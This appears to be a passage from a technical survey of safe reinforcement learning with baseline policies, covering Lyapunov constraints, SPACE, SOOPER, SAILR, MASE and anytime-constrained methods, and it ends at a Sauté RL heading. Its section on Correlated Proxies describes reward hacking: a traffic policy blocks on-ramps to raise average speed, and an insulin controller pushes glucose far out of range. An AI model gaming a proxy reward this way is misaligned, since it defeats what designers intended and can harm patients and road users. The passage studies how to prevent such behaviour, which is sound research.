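Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline that meets the expected-cost budget and divide its margin among the steps. Lyapunov functions come from control theory, where they track a quantity, such as energy, that a system steadily loses. Here the function L(s) is an allowance for the cost still to come from state s. At the start of the episode it is at most B. In every state until the episode ends, including the first, a policy π must satisfy

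$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[c(s,a) + L(s')\bigr] \le L(s),$$

where s′ is the next state. In words, the cost of this step plus the allowance needed afterwards can't exceed, on average, the allowance available now. Adding up these inequalities over an episode cancels all the intermediate allowances and leaves V_c(π) ≤ B.

If L were the baseline's expected remaining cost, the learner could do nothing that costs more than the baseline. So the method adds some slack to the cost of every step. The simplest choice is the baseline margin m divided by the baseline's expected episode length, which is 8/40 = 0.2 per step for the 40-step task. If an action would raise the expected cost of the rest of the episode by 5, the learner may take it with probability 4% in that state and must otherwise match the baseline's expected cost. Slack that the learner doesn't use in one state is not available in the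 next.

These state-by-state limits may exclude the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that the limits allow the best policy if the baseline is already very similar to it. With step costs of at most 1 and episodes of at most H steps, their condition requires the total variation distance between the two policies to be at most m/(2H²) in every state. In the 40-step task that is 0.0025, so the baseline would need almost the same action probabilities as the best policy to meet this condition, which is also hard to check because the best policy is unknown.

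The algorithm makes each new policy the next baseline and recalculates the slack. If the costs and dynamics are known exactly, every policy stays within the expected-cost budget, and reward never falls from one policy to the next. But Chow and colleagues have no proof that the policies reach the best one. As with CPO, the learner can end up far from the original baseline.

They tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid in which a vehicle had to reach a goal, with a cost of 1 for each step on an obstacle. When the algorithm was given the dynamics, its main version met the budget and earned good rewards at every obstacle density. For the versions that used neural networks to learn from experience, the researchers made the task harder by starting from a randomised policy instead of a known safe one. Once these versions had found a safe policy, meaning one whose average cost was within the budget,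 all later policies in the experiments were also safe, while a penalty method was more likely to exceed the budget.

This method checks every state, but it does not enforce a budget in every episode, because the allowance L(s) depends on the current state and not on the cost so far. A vehicle that has crossed five obstacles through bad luck gets the same allowance as one that reaches the same square without crossing any.

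### SPACE and unsafe baselines

In 2021, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, addressed a different situation. A company may have recordings of human drivers, or a controller from an older task, that are useful but break the new safety rules. Staying close to such a baseline would preserve its violations. Their algorithm, SPACE, therefore uses it as a source of advice and enforces safety separately. Each update has three steps:

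1. Improve the reward while staying close to the latest policy, much as CPO does.
2. Move the result to the nearest policy whose total KL divergence from the baseline over an episode, with later steps discounted, is within a limit.
3. Move that result to the nearest policy whose estimated expected cost is within budget.

The cost step comes last, so meeting the budget takes priority over staying close to the baseline. The distance limit in the second step starts small and grows whenever an update has raised the cost or lowered the reward. The increase is proportional to the square of the gap between the current cost and the budget. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the region around the baseline overlap with the set of safe policies, but not that the region includes the best safe policy.

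The experiments tested SPACE on two simulated robot tasks, two traffic-control tasks and a car-racing game, with five runs each. The racing baseline came from a human player's recorded driving, which earned very little reward, and the constraint was to brake at most five times. SPACE was the only method that ended up satisfying the constraint in every task. On average, it earned 40% more reward than the alternatives, with a tenth of the violations. In the circle task, letting the distance limit grow gave 2.3 times the reward of a fixed limit.

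The rival methods in the comparison added a reward for imitating the baseline, with a weight of 1. Two of them were supposed to reduce this weight over time, but the printed rule raises it to a power between 0 and 1, which leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. This weakens the comparison, because continuing to reward imitation of a poor baseline may explain some of the rival methods' bad results.

SPACE does not guarantee safety from the first episode either. The learner can't start from the baseline in this set-up. Yang and colleagues report that SPACE gets within the budget at least twice as fast as competing methods. Later methods such as StepMix (2023) and S-OPS (2025) went back to requiring a safe baseline, but they judge policies by estimated reward or cost and don't limit how far a policy can be from the baseline.

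### Limiting the states that a policy reaches

Limiting distance from the baseline can also guard against harm that the designer forgot to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on the stated reward but does badly at what the designer wanted. The paper assumes that the stated reward, or proxy, correlates with the true reward in the situations the baseline normally encounters. In its traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drove normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps remained stuck.

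The cure that they propose limits the change in a policy's occupancy measure, μ(s,a), which is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_b(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}.$$

Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the baseline. Let G and G̃ be the learner's gains over the baseline in average true and proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the baseline. If the learner does nothing that the baseline never does, then

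$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the same proxy gain required χ² = 1, the lower limit would be −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the baseline.

Chi-squared divergence also limits increases in the probability of rare events more tightly than KL does. A chi-squared limit of 0.04 over whole episodes would let a baseline violation rate of 0.1% rise to 0.73%. A KL limit of 0.02, which allows about the same changes to common outcomes, would let it rise to 1.2%.

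A limit on action probabilities alone would not give the same protection. In one simulation, a controller gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, so its actions looked much like the baseline's. But the shortfalls accumulated, and glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

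Small changes in action have such large effects when they push in the same direction and nothing corrects them. Suppose a car moves 1 cm to the left or right at each step, and the baseline chooses left 50% of the time while the learner chooses left 55% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the car is at least a metre to the left of its starting position in about 0.1% of episodes under the baseline and in about half under the learner. The divergence is 0.005 per step and adds up to 5 over the episode. If a lane-keeping system removed a tenth of the car's offset before each move, the learner's average offset would settle at only 1 cm.

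States that are hard to leave have a similar effect. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a very broad family of action-divergence penalties can rule out reward hacking in every environment. In their counterexample, the baseline leaves a good state with a small probability at each step and can't return. The learner leaves with twice that probability. It acts almost the same as the baseline but spends about a third less time in the good state. This remains true however small the leaving probability is, if the horizon is correspondingly long. When an episode is a single decision, as it usually is when language models are trained with a KL penalty, limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent.

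In the experiments, a second neural network estimated how far the learner's occupancy had moved, and the algorithm subtracted a penalty from the proxy reward. The median true rewards over five runs were as follows, where higher is better:

| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no limit | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
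| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the glucose task, a KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well (−48.9), so nearly all of the improvement came from comparing the states reached. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone scored only −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward it produced. A designer who has only the proxy can't do this, although the occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of strengths.

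An occupancy measure is an average over episodes, so limiting its distance from the baseline's doesn't limit how bad a single episode can be. S-OPS draws a policy before each episode, which gives the same occupancy measure as the equivalent step-by-step mixture but makes very costly episodes far more common. For a distance limit to also limit the chance of a bad episode, the learner has to measure distance over whole episodes. The longer the episodes are, the less its policy may then differ from the baseline at each step.

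## Handing control back to the baseline during an episode

S-OPS and most of the other methods described so far choose a policy before the episode and follow it to the end. A learner can instead start the episode in control and hand over to the baseline when its next action looks too risky. This lets it try unfamiliar actions one at a time. Taking one unfamiliar action and then following the baseline is usually less risky than following an unfamiliar policy for a whole episode.

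### The handover test

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, tests every action before the learner takes it. Suppose that the learner is in state s_h and proposes action a_h. The algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate, Q̂_b(s_h, a_h), of the cost of taking that action and then following the baseline for the rest of the episode. It adds the cost already incurred, and the learner may act if

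$$\sum_{j<h} c_j + \hat{Q}_b(s_h,a_h) < B.$$

Otherwise the baseline takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. (Wendl and colleagues also discount later costs, which the formula leaves out.) With B = 10, an episode might go like this:

| Step | Cost so far | Estimate for the action, then the baseline | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | learner |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 | learner |
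| 11 | 3 | 8 | 11 | baseline, until the end |

The baseline takes over when the episode's cumulative cost is only 3. Waiting until the cost reached 10 would be too late, because the baseline may incur further costs while returning to safety.

The estimate comes from a learned model of the dynamics. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the next state and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. It simulates the proposed action followed by the baseline's actions, and adds a penalty at each step in proportion to the uncertainty. Where data are scarce, the penalty is large and the baseline takes over early. Each handover also yields data on how the baseline performs in states that it would never have reached by itself. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the learner can explore further before the baseline takes over.

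The theory requires a very heavy penalty on uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, nine state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the penalty's weight is about 4,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 4 to the estimated cost of a step, even though a step can cost at most 1. In practice, the weight is tuned. When Wendl and colleagues varied it in a task where a cart swings up a pole, heavier penalties kept the cost within budget more reliably but earned less reward.

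### Practising in a model where handover ends the episode

The learner trains in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A failed test ends the simulated episode, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the baseline would still have earned. If that estimate is 6, a route that triggers a handover is worth 6 from that point on, so the learner will prefer a route that passes every test and earns 9. The learner can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with no cost constraint.

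Wendl and colleagues also tried leaving out these endings. Without them, the learner could not tell during practice that its plans would trigger a handover. In the pole task and a simulated car race, it kept incurring high costs and did not reach the best safe performance.

During practice, the learner earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The bonus helps it discover better routes and collect data that lower the pessimistic cost estimates, so more actions pass the test. Several earlier methods collect such data in a separate phase that ignores reward, so they may perform arbitrarily badly until that phase ends.

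### The safety theorem and repeated risks

The safety theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. The dynamics must also belong to a class of functions of known, limited complexity, and the baseline must meet the budget under every model in the learner's initial set of possible models. Under these assumptions, the model's error bars contain the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever they do, every episode satisfies the constraint.

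That constraint limits expected cost. The test counts the cost the episode has already incurred, but it uses an average for the remaining cost, so it doesn't limit the episode's actual total. Suppose B = 10, the episode has already cost 6, and the estimate for the rest is 3. The sum is 9, so the learner continues. If the 3 is the average of a 90% chance of no further cost and a 10% chance of 30, one such episode in ten ends at a cost of 36. Replacing the expected remaining cost with its worst case would prevent this.

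Repeated risks can push even the expected cost over the budget. Suppose a vehicle passes a series of shortcuts, each with a 10% chance of leaving it stuck. Getting stuck costs 30 whatever any policy does next, and a shortcut otherwise costs nothing. The baseline stays on the main road, also at no cost. At the first shortcut the sum is 0 + 3, so the learner may take it. If the vehicle gets through, the sum at the next shortcut is again 3, so the learner may take that one too. If the vehicle gets stuck, the baseline takes over and incurs the 30.

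| Shortcuts on the route | Episodes that get stuck | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 34% | 10.3 |
| 10 | 65% | 19.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 26.4 |

With ten shortcuts, the expected cost is nearly twice the budget, even though every action passed the test and every estimate was exact. The smoothness assumptions don't seem to rule this out, since the danger beside a road can rise both smoothly and steeply.

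The printed proof fails here because it treats the handover time as fixed in advance. It uses the sum that passed the test one step earlier, 3 in this example, as a bound on the expected cost of an episode with a handover. But handovers in this example happen only after bad luck, and those episodes cost 30. If danger builds up gradually, the baseline takes over when the sum is only slightly above the budget, so the error should be small.

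A different test would restore the bound on expected cost. The learner could start each episode with the baseline margin m as an allowance. Before each action, it would deduct the action's extra expected cost, which is the expected cost of taking the action and then following the baseline, minus that of following the baseline straight away. It would hand control to the baseline once the next deduction would exceed the remaining allowance. Costs that turned out lower than expected would not add to the allowance. The deductions can't exceed m in total, so the expected cost is at most V_c(π_b) + m = B. In the example, m is 10 and each shortcut uses up 3, so the learner could take three shortcuts, for an expected cost of 8.1.

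### The regret bound

Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret over all K episodes, whereas many earlier results for this kind of problem cover only the final policy. Their bound is of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{K},$$

where Γ, the information gain, measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. It grows with K, and the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than K^{1/7}. This restricts the result to very smooth dynamics.

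The proof relies on handovers becoming less frequent as the model improves, which need not happen when costs are partly random. Suppose that in one episode out of ten, a gust blows a car into gravel at the start. This costs 12 whatever the car does, and driving afterwards adds no cost. The expected cost is 1.2, well within a budget of 10, so the best permitted policy drives fast even after the gust. SOOPER instead runs the slow baseline for the rest of every such episode, because the accumulated cost is already above 10. However much data it collects, the learner loses the same reward in each of these episodes, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

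### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The simulated experiments covered five tasks, including walking, steering to a goal among hazards, and car racing. Wendl and colleagues trained each baseline on altered dynamics so that it would be imperfect in the real task. For the race, they trained it on a simplified car model that ignored how the tyres interact with the ground. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier handover method, and with two standard CMDP algorithms that don't guarantee safety during training. All methods started from the same baseline, and each ran five times.

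SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in every task, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. However, the researchers measured each policy's cost as an average over 128 episodes, which would not reveal single episodes like the one that ended at 36.

SOOPER also stayed within budget when the learner saw only small greyscale images, when the baseline was learned from two million recorded steps, and when random disturbances shifted actions, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25.

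In another experiment, the learner benefited from starting with the baseline's skills. The researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. SOOPER adapted quickly when the learner's policy started as a copy of the baseline, which had practised with the larger goal. When the learner started from scratch and used the baseline only for handovers, it failed to converge within 200 episodes. SAILR started from the same trained policy, with a backup that only braked. It met the constraint but learned more slowly.

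In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. The baseline came from a simulator. Over five runs, the learner eventually earned roughly twice the baseline's reward, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout. A repeat test used a baseline trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and again the reward rose while the cost stayed within budget.

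### Comparing each action with the baseline

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced SAILR, which assigns a cost of 1 to entering an unsafe state. The agent can't leave an unsafe state, so the expected cost is the probability of failure, with later failures discounted. When the learner proposes an action, SAILR estimates how much that action would raise the probability of failure compared with letting the baseline act. If the increase is more than a threshold η, the baseline acts instead, regardless of the cost so far.

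With exact estimates and a discount factor γ, the combined policy's probability of failure is at most

$$\Pr(\text{failure under the baseline}) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound does count repeated risks because it adds up the allowance for every step, so the allowance has to be tiny. With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.001 can add up to 10 percentage points to the probability of failure. An η of 0.01 allows an increase of 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Setting η to zero makes the combined policy at least as safe as the baseline, but the learner then can't use the baseline margin to try riskier actions.

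SAILR also ends the training episode when the baseline intervenes, but it gives the learner a fixed penalty of 1 instead of the baseline's remaining reward. It is designed to produce a final policy that can run without the baseline. Wagener and colleagues prove that removing the baseline raises the probability of failure by at most ε, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible score in the modified training problem. The policy must be very close to optimal for this bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99, total reward can reach 100, but a shortfall of only 1 makes the bound useless because a probability can't rise by more than 1. Guaranteeing an increase of at most 5 percentage points requires a policy within 0.05 of the best score.

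The interventions also reduce reward. If the best policy would trigger one with probability q, the learned policy may earn up to 2q/(1 − γ) + ε less than the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and q = 10%, the first term is 20, out of a possible reward of 100.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot that had to follow a circle and on a running robot that had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. SAILR committed far fewer violations during training than CPO or methods that adjust a penalty. For the running robot, a version with a simple rule based on the link's predicted height prevented every violation during training, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the rule blocked every available action in some states, so the learner couldn't avoid the penalty there by behaving more safely.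 Versions that looked several steps ahead did produce safe final policies.

### An emergency stop instead of a baseline

Wachi and colleagues' algorithm, MASE, replaces the baseline with an emergency stop. They assume that the agent can stop in any state and return immediately to the start. At each step, MASE checks whether any action has a pessimistic cost estimate that fits within the remaining budget. If none does, it stops the episode and penalises the action that led there. The penalty is smaller when the cost estimates are less precise, because stops early in training often turn out to have been unnecessary. MASE also revises old penalties as its estimates improve.

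With probability at least 1 − δ, no step costs more than the remaining budget, so the realised cost of every episode stays within B. MASE can guarantee this in a random environment because it only has to predict the cost of the next step. A stuck vehicle that incurs its 30 units of cost one at a time could stop when the total reached 10.

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two simulated navigation tasks in which each unsafe step had a cost of 1 and each episode had a budget of 20. In five runs, MASE never exceeded the budget, while CPO and two other algorithms exceeded it repeatedly. Sauté RL, which is also designed to limit realised cost, was much safer than those three but still exceeded the budget in some episodes. MASE's final policy earned less reward than the other algorithms' policies, probably because frequent stops limited its exploration.

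The perfect safety record is weak evidence for the learned cost estimates. No step can cost more than 1, so every action passes the test while at least 1 unit of the budget remains. An agent that counted its unsafe steps and stopped at 20 would have had the same record without estimating anything.

### When the baseline cannot recover

In the earlier example of a car going too fast into a bend, suppose that the baseline is certain to crash. SOOPER's test should prevent this by predicting the crash before the car speeds up. But the baseline has never visited the states involved, so the prediction depends on the model's error bars where data are scarcest. If the error bars are too narrow, the test lets the learner continue until the danger is obvious, then hands over control too late for the baseline to avoid the crash. The handover is permanent, so the baseline keeps control even if the learner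 has a better way of taking the bend.

A baseline that recovers badly limits reward even when the model is perfect. If the baseline crashes on any bend above 50 km/h, every faster approach fails the test, even if the best policy could take the bend safely at 70. The assumption that the baseline's cost from any state is no higher than the best policy's excludes this case. The safety proof by Wendl and colleagues doesn't use this assumption, but without it the learner may never be allowed to follow the best policy.

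SAILR does the opposite in the fast bend and leaves the learner in control. No action can be riskier than a baseline that is certain to crash, so the test never triggers. Wagener and colleagues designed it this way because the learner might still find a way out. The design also lets them assume only that the baseline is safe when run from the start of the episode. Their theorem limits how often the car gets into such a state, but SAILR offers no protection once it is there.

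MASE doesn't handle cases where the emergency stop fails to work as assumed. A fast-moving car needs distance to stop, and a drone falls if it cuts its motors. If the agent triggers the stop when its budget is almost used up, the cost of stopping can take the episode over the limit. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops may require expensive human help. They suggest the agent could learn a policy for returning to the start, but leave this to future work.

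Another approach is to check before acting that the agent can return to safety. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent carry out a plan only if it avoids all forbidden states and ends in a set of states already known to be safe, under every model that fits the data and every possible disturbance. The agent doesn't have to return each time, because it can replan on the way as long as the new plan also leads back. It therefore needs no resets, and it would not enter the bend at a speed from which it might be unable to recover.

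This stricter check requires disturbances to have a known maximum size. SOOPER assumes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, so no plan could pass with certainty if a large enough disturbance could push the system into a forbidden state. The agent may also miss the best policy if every series of gradual changes leading to it passes through unsafe policies.

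## Keeping the realised cost of each episode within the budget

SOOPER's handover test uses the expected remaining cost, so an unlucky episode can still end far over the budget B. A stricter test that uses the largest possible remaining cost keeps every episode within B.

### The worst-case rule

Let U_h be the cost that the episode has incurred before step h. Let W_h(s) be the largest total cost that the baseline could incur from state s at step h to the end of the episode, however bad its luck. In state s_h, the learner may take action a only if

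$$U_h + c_{\max}(s_h,a) + \max_{s'} W_{h+1}(s') \le B.$$

Here c_max(s_h, a) is the largest cost the action could have, and the maximum runs over every state s′ that could follow. If no action passes, the learner takes the baseline's action.

The rule keeps the cost of every episode within the budget if W_1(s_1) ≤ B, that is, if the baseline never exceeds the budget when it runs for the whole episode. The proof uses induction to establish that U_h + W_h(s_h) ≤ B at every step, so switching to the baseline would always be safe.

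- At the first step, U_1 = 0 and the claim is the assumption about the baseline.
- Suppose the claim holds at step h. If the learner takes an action that passed the test, the new cost so far is at most U_h + c_max(s_h, a), and W_{h+1} of the new state is at most the maximum in the test. Their sum is therefore at most B. If the learner takes the baseline's action, the cost of that step plus W_{h+1} of the new state is at most W_h(s_h), because W_h already covers everything that can happen at that step. The sum is again at most B.
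- After the last step, no further cost can occur, so W_{H+1} = 0 and the total cost U_{H+1} is at most B.

The agent can take the baseline's own action without testing it. That action could even fail the test, because the test adds the largest possible cost of the step to the largest possible cost afterwards, and the two may never occur in the same episode.

This rule allows or forbids an action regardless of how rarely the learner would take it, so random mixtures don't help. The warehouse cart could drive fast on a third of its first trips because the expected-cost constraint averages cost over the random choice.

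The rule can still allow plenty of exploration when costs are predictable. In the earlier 40-step task, with B = 10 and a cost of 0.05 for each baseline action and 1 for each exploratory one, the rule allows eight exploratory actions per episode, for a total cost of 9.6. S-OPS averages about 8.4 per episode, but it takes all 40 in about one episode in five and none in the rest. If each exploratory action actually cost only 0.3, the learner could take 29 in an episode, because the test replaces the largest possible cost of a step with the actual cost once the step is over. The main drawback is that the learner rarely observes the exploratory policy over a full episode.

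### What the learner has to know

To apply the rule, the learner needs an upper limit on each action's cost, the set of states that could follow that action, and W for each of those states. It must also observe costs as they occur, not just at the end of the episode.

An upper limit on cost is usually easy to find, since 1 per step will do if the budget is large enough. The set of possible next states is much harder to find, because data can't prove that a state will never follow an action. If 10,000 tries of an action have never led to a ditch, the probability of the ditch could still be about 0.03%.

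In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) therefore assume that the learner knows the possible next states in advance, though not their probabilities. They argue that without this knowledge, any safe algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to the length of training. A learner may never try the best action if it wrongly thinks that action could lead to an unsafe state, and it will eventually enter an unsafe state if it overlooks a transition that really can lead there.

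W is easy to determine for an agent that bids in advertising auctions, because it can stop bidding at any point and spend nothing more. For a driving controller, W has to cover every state the learner could reach, including speeds and positions the baseline never reaches by itself.

If the learner estimates these quantities and its limits are all correct with probability 1 − δ, then every episode of the run stays within budget with at least that probability. When the limits are correct, bad luck cannot push an episode over budget, as it still can under the expected-cost theorems.

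### When chance leaves no choice

Randomness in the environment can make W very large even if high costs are extremely unlikely. Suppose a robot's baseline route passes ten doors. Each door has a 1% chance of opening into the robot's path, at a cost of 1. The baseline's expected cost is 0.1, so with B = 10 the margin m is 9.9. But W is 10 at the start, so the learner cannot do anything that could add to the cost. Each door that stays shut frees one unit of the budget for exploration.

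With an eleventh door, W is 11. No action then passes the test at the start, and even the baseline's action has no guarantee, although the probability that all eleven doors open is 10⁻²². If disturbances are unbounded, as with Gaussian noise, the same can happen in every state.

In practice, a designer would leave such events out of the calculation. If the omitted events have a combined probability of at most p per episode, the same proof shows that each episode stays within budget with probability at least 1 − p. This is a chance constraint, and the designer has to justify p.

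The test may also fail because the baseline is poor at limiting its worst-case cost. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that if the costs and dynamics are known, working backwards from the last step gives the policy with the smallest worst-case cost. Replacing W with that policy's worst-case remaining cost would allow more actions. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't compute that policy this way, so it has to rely on the baseline.

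### Why the policy must see the cost so far

The rule depends on U_h, so two episodes in the same state can have different allowed actions. A policy that depends only on the environment's state can't adjust to this difference, and it may lose all its reward as a result.

In a two-step task with a budget of B = 5, the first step costs 0 or 5 with equal probability whatever the agent does, and the state doesn't record which. At the second step, the agent can take an action that costs 5 and gives a reward of 1, or one that costs nothing and gives no reward.

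A policy without memory takes the costly action with some fixed probability q. Its expected cost is 2.5 + 5q, so the expected-cost constraint allows q = 0.5. With that q, the first step costs 5 and the agent then takes the costly action in a quarter of episodes, for a total cost of 10. A policy whose action depends on the first cost can take the costly action whenever that cost is 0, and only then, so that every episode costs exactly 5.

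| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Episodes above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, costly action half the time | 0.5 | 5 | 25% |
| No memory, never the costly action | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Costly action only after a first cost of 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% |

Here, a policy that observes the first cost can meet the realised-cost constraint without losing reward. An expected-cost method does not favour this policy over the one that exceeds the budget in 25% of episodes, because both have the same expected reward and cost. Lowering the expected-cost budget does not solve the problem, because a policy without memory never exceeds 5 only if the budget is cut to 2.5, and it then earns no reward.

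This example comes from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024). In their version, the reward for the costly action can be set arbitrarily high, so the reward lost through lack of memory can be arbitrarily large. They also extend the example to make the overspending arbitrarily large, but there the unavoidable first cost can exceed the budget by itself, in which case no policy could have met the constraint.

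Other constraints can require memory without limiting the realised cost. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected remaining cost after every history the agent could encounter. A robot that reaches a crowded room must then have an acceptable expected risk from that point on, even if its expected risk was low at the start of the day. In the paper's example, two starting states lead to the same later state, but only one of them allows any further cost, so the agent has to remember where it started. Gan and Mandal show that finding even a near-optimal memoryless policy is intractable in general, while a near-optimal policy with memory can be computed efficiently if small violations are acceptable.

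Their limit depends on the current state but not on the cost the agent has already incurred. With a limit of 5 at both steps of the two-step task, the memoryless policy that takes the costly action half the time is acceptable, although its total cost can reach 10.

### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu study the requirement that the running total never exceed the budget at any point in the episode:

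$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } h \le H\right) = 1.$$

If costs can't be negative, the running total never falls, and this is the same as requiring the final total to be at most B. The difference matters when an agent can recover what it has spent. A car with a 50-litre tank can't drive 60 litres' worth of road and refuel afterwards, even though its net use at the end would be within the limit. (The name can mislead. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "anytime" for an expected-cost constraint that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, at every iteration of training.)

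The method of McMahan and Zhu adds the running total to the state. It builds the enlarged state space forwards:

1. Start with the initial state and a running total of 0.
2. For each pair of state and total reached so far, keep only the actions whose largest possible cost fits within the rest of the budget.
3. Add every pair that these actions could produce, and repeat for the next step.

In the two-step task, the second step has two pairs, one with a total of 0 and one with a total of 5. Both actions are available when the total is 0, but only the zero-cost action is available when it is 5. An ordinary planning method then finds the policy that earns 0.5.

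Step 2 doesn't look ahead, so some pairs may be dead ends where every action would exceed the budget. The planner assigns these a value of minus infinity and works backwards, which rules out every action that might lead to one. If a zero-cost action is always available, there are no dead ends. Always taking that action is the do-nothing baseline, whose W is zero everywhere, so the worst-case rule reduces to the check in step 2.

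McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best policy for the original one. Unlike the best policy for the warehouse cart, it doesn't have to randomise. Every action that a randomising policy might take must be safe, so the agent can pick the one that leads to the most reward.

The enlarged problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a cost constraint, so any standard algorithm can solve it. Learning can still be unsafe, because a learner that doesn't yet know the dynamics can enter a dead end. The learner also has to know the possible costs before it can carry out step 2. McMahan and Zhu list learning without exceeding the budget as an open question.

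Assuming a baseline with a known W settles part of that question. If the learner also knows the possible costs and next states, the worst-case rule fixes the allowed actions in advance, and an ordinary algorithm can choose among them without ever exceeding the budget. The usual regret bound of √(H³SAK) applies, with S multiplied by the number of possible running totals. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, B = 5 and costs in multiples of 0.5, there are 11 totals, and the bound for a million episodes is about 660,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding leading term for DOPE+ was 6.3 million with a margin of 1. The comparison favours the worst-case rule because its learner knows from the start which actions are safe. Its regret is also measured against the best policy the rule allows, which may collect less reward than the best policy that meets the constraint.

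### How hard the best policy is to compute

The number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each step adds one of two amounts and no two combinations have the same sum, 15 steps produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals and 40 steps produce about a trillion. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took around a minute on a 15-step task of this kind with only one state.

They prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many famous problems that have no known ones. One of these is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. It becomes an anytime-constrained task if each step offers one item, taking the item earns its value as reward and adds its weight to the cost, and the budget is the weight limit.

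Finding any policy that meets the constraints is already NP-hard with two budgets. Suppose each step presents a number, and the agent must add it to one of two totals. If each total has a budget of half the overall sum, the agent can stay within both budgets only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they can is NP-hard.

A good policy can be hard to find even when a safe one is known. Suppose the agent can either stay out at the start, with zero cost and zero reward, or enter, which earns 1 and commits it to splitting the numbers. Staying out is a safe baseline, but to learn whether any safe policy earns more than zero, the agent still has to solve the splitting problem.

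For a single budget, rounding the costs makes the problem manageable. McMahan and Zhu round each step's cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the amount by which the user will let the total cost exceed the budget B. The rounding errors add up to at most ε. With 40 steps, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the running total of rounded costs takes only about 4,000 values. The policy achieves at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within B, but the cost of an episode may reach 10.1.

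Running the same method with a budget of B − ε guarantees that the total never exceeds B. The reward may then fall sharply, because a small change in the budget can rule out the best actions. In the two-step task, no policy would meet the constraint with a budget of 4.99.

McMahan and Zhu ran both versions on random tasks with up to 50 steps. The stricter version earned almost as much reward, even in the worst trial. The rounded method also solved 100-step tasks in about two seconds, but the budget in that test was 100 and no step cost more than 1, so no policy could have violated the constraint.

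McMahan later found a way to keep the budget exact. His method adds the reward still required to the state, rather than the cost so far, and searches for the policy that meets this requirement at the lowest cost. It rounds rewards instead of costs, so any rounding error slightly reduces the reward without exceeding the budget. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the accuracy required.

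This works for one budget that the agent must always meet. McMahan notes that the problem is, in general, impossible to approximate efficiently with two or more such budgets, or with a chance constraint, which allows a small probability of exceeding the budget. Allowing that small probability can therefore make the best policy harder to compute.

### Sauté RL

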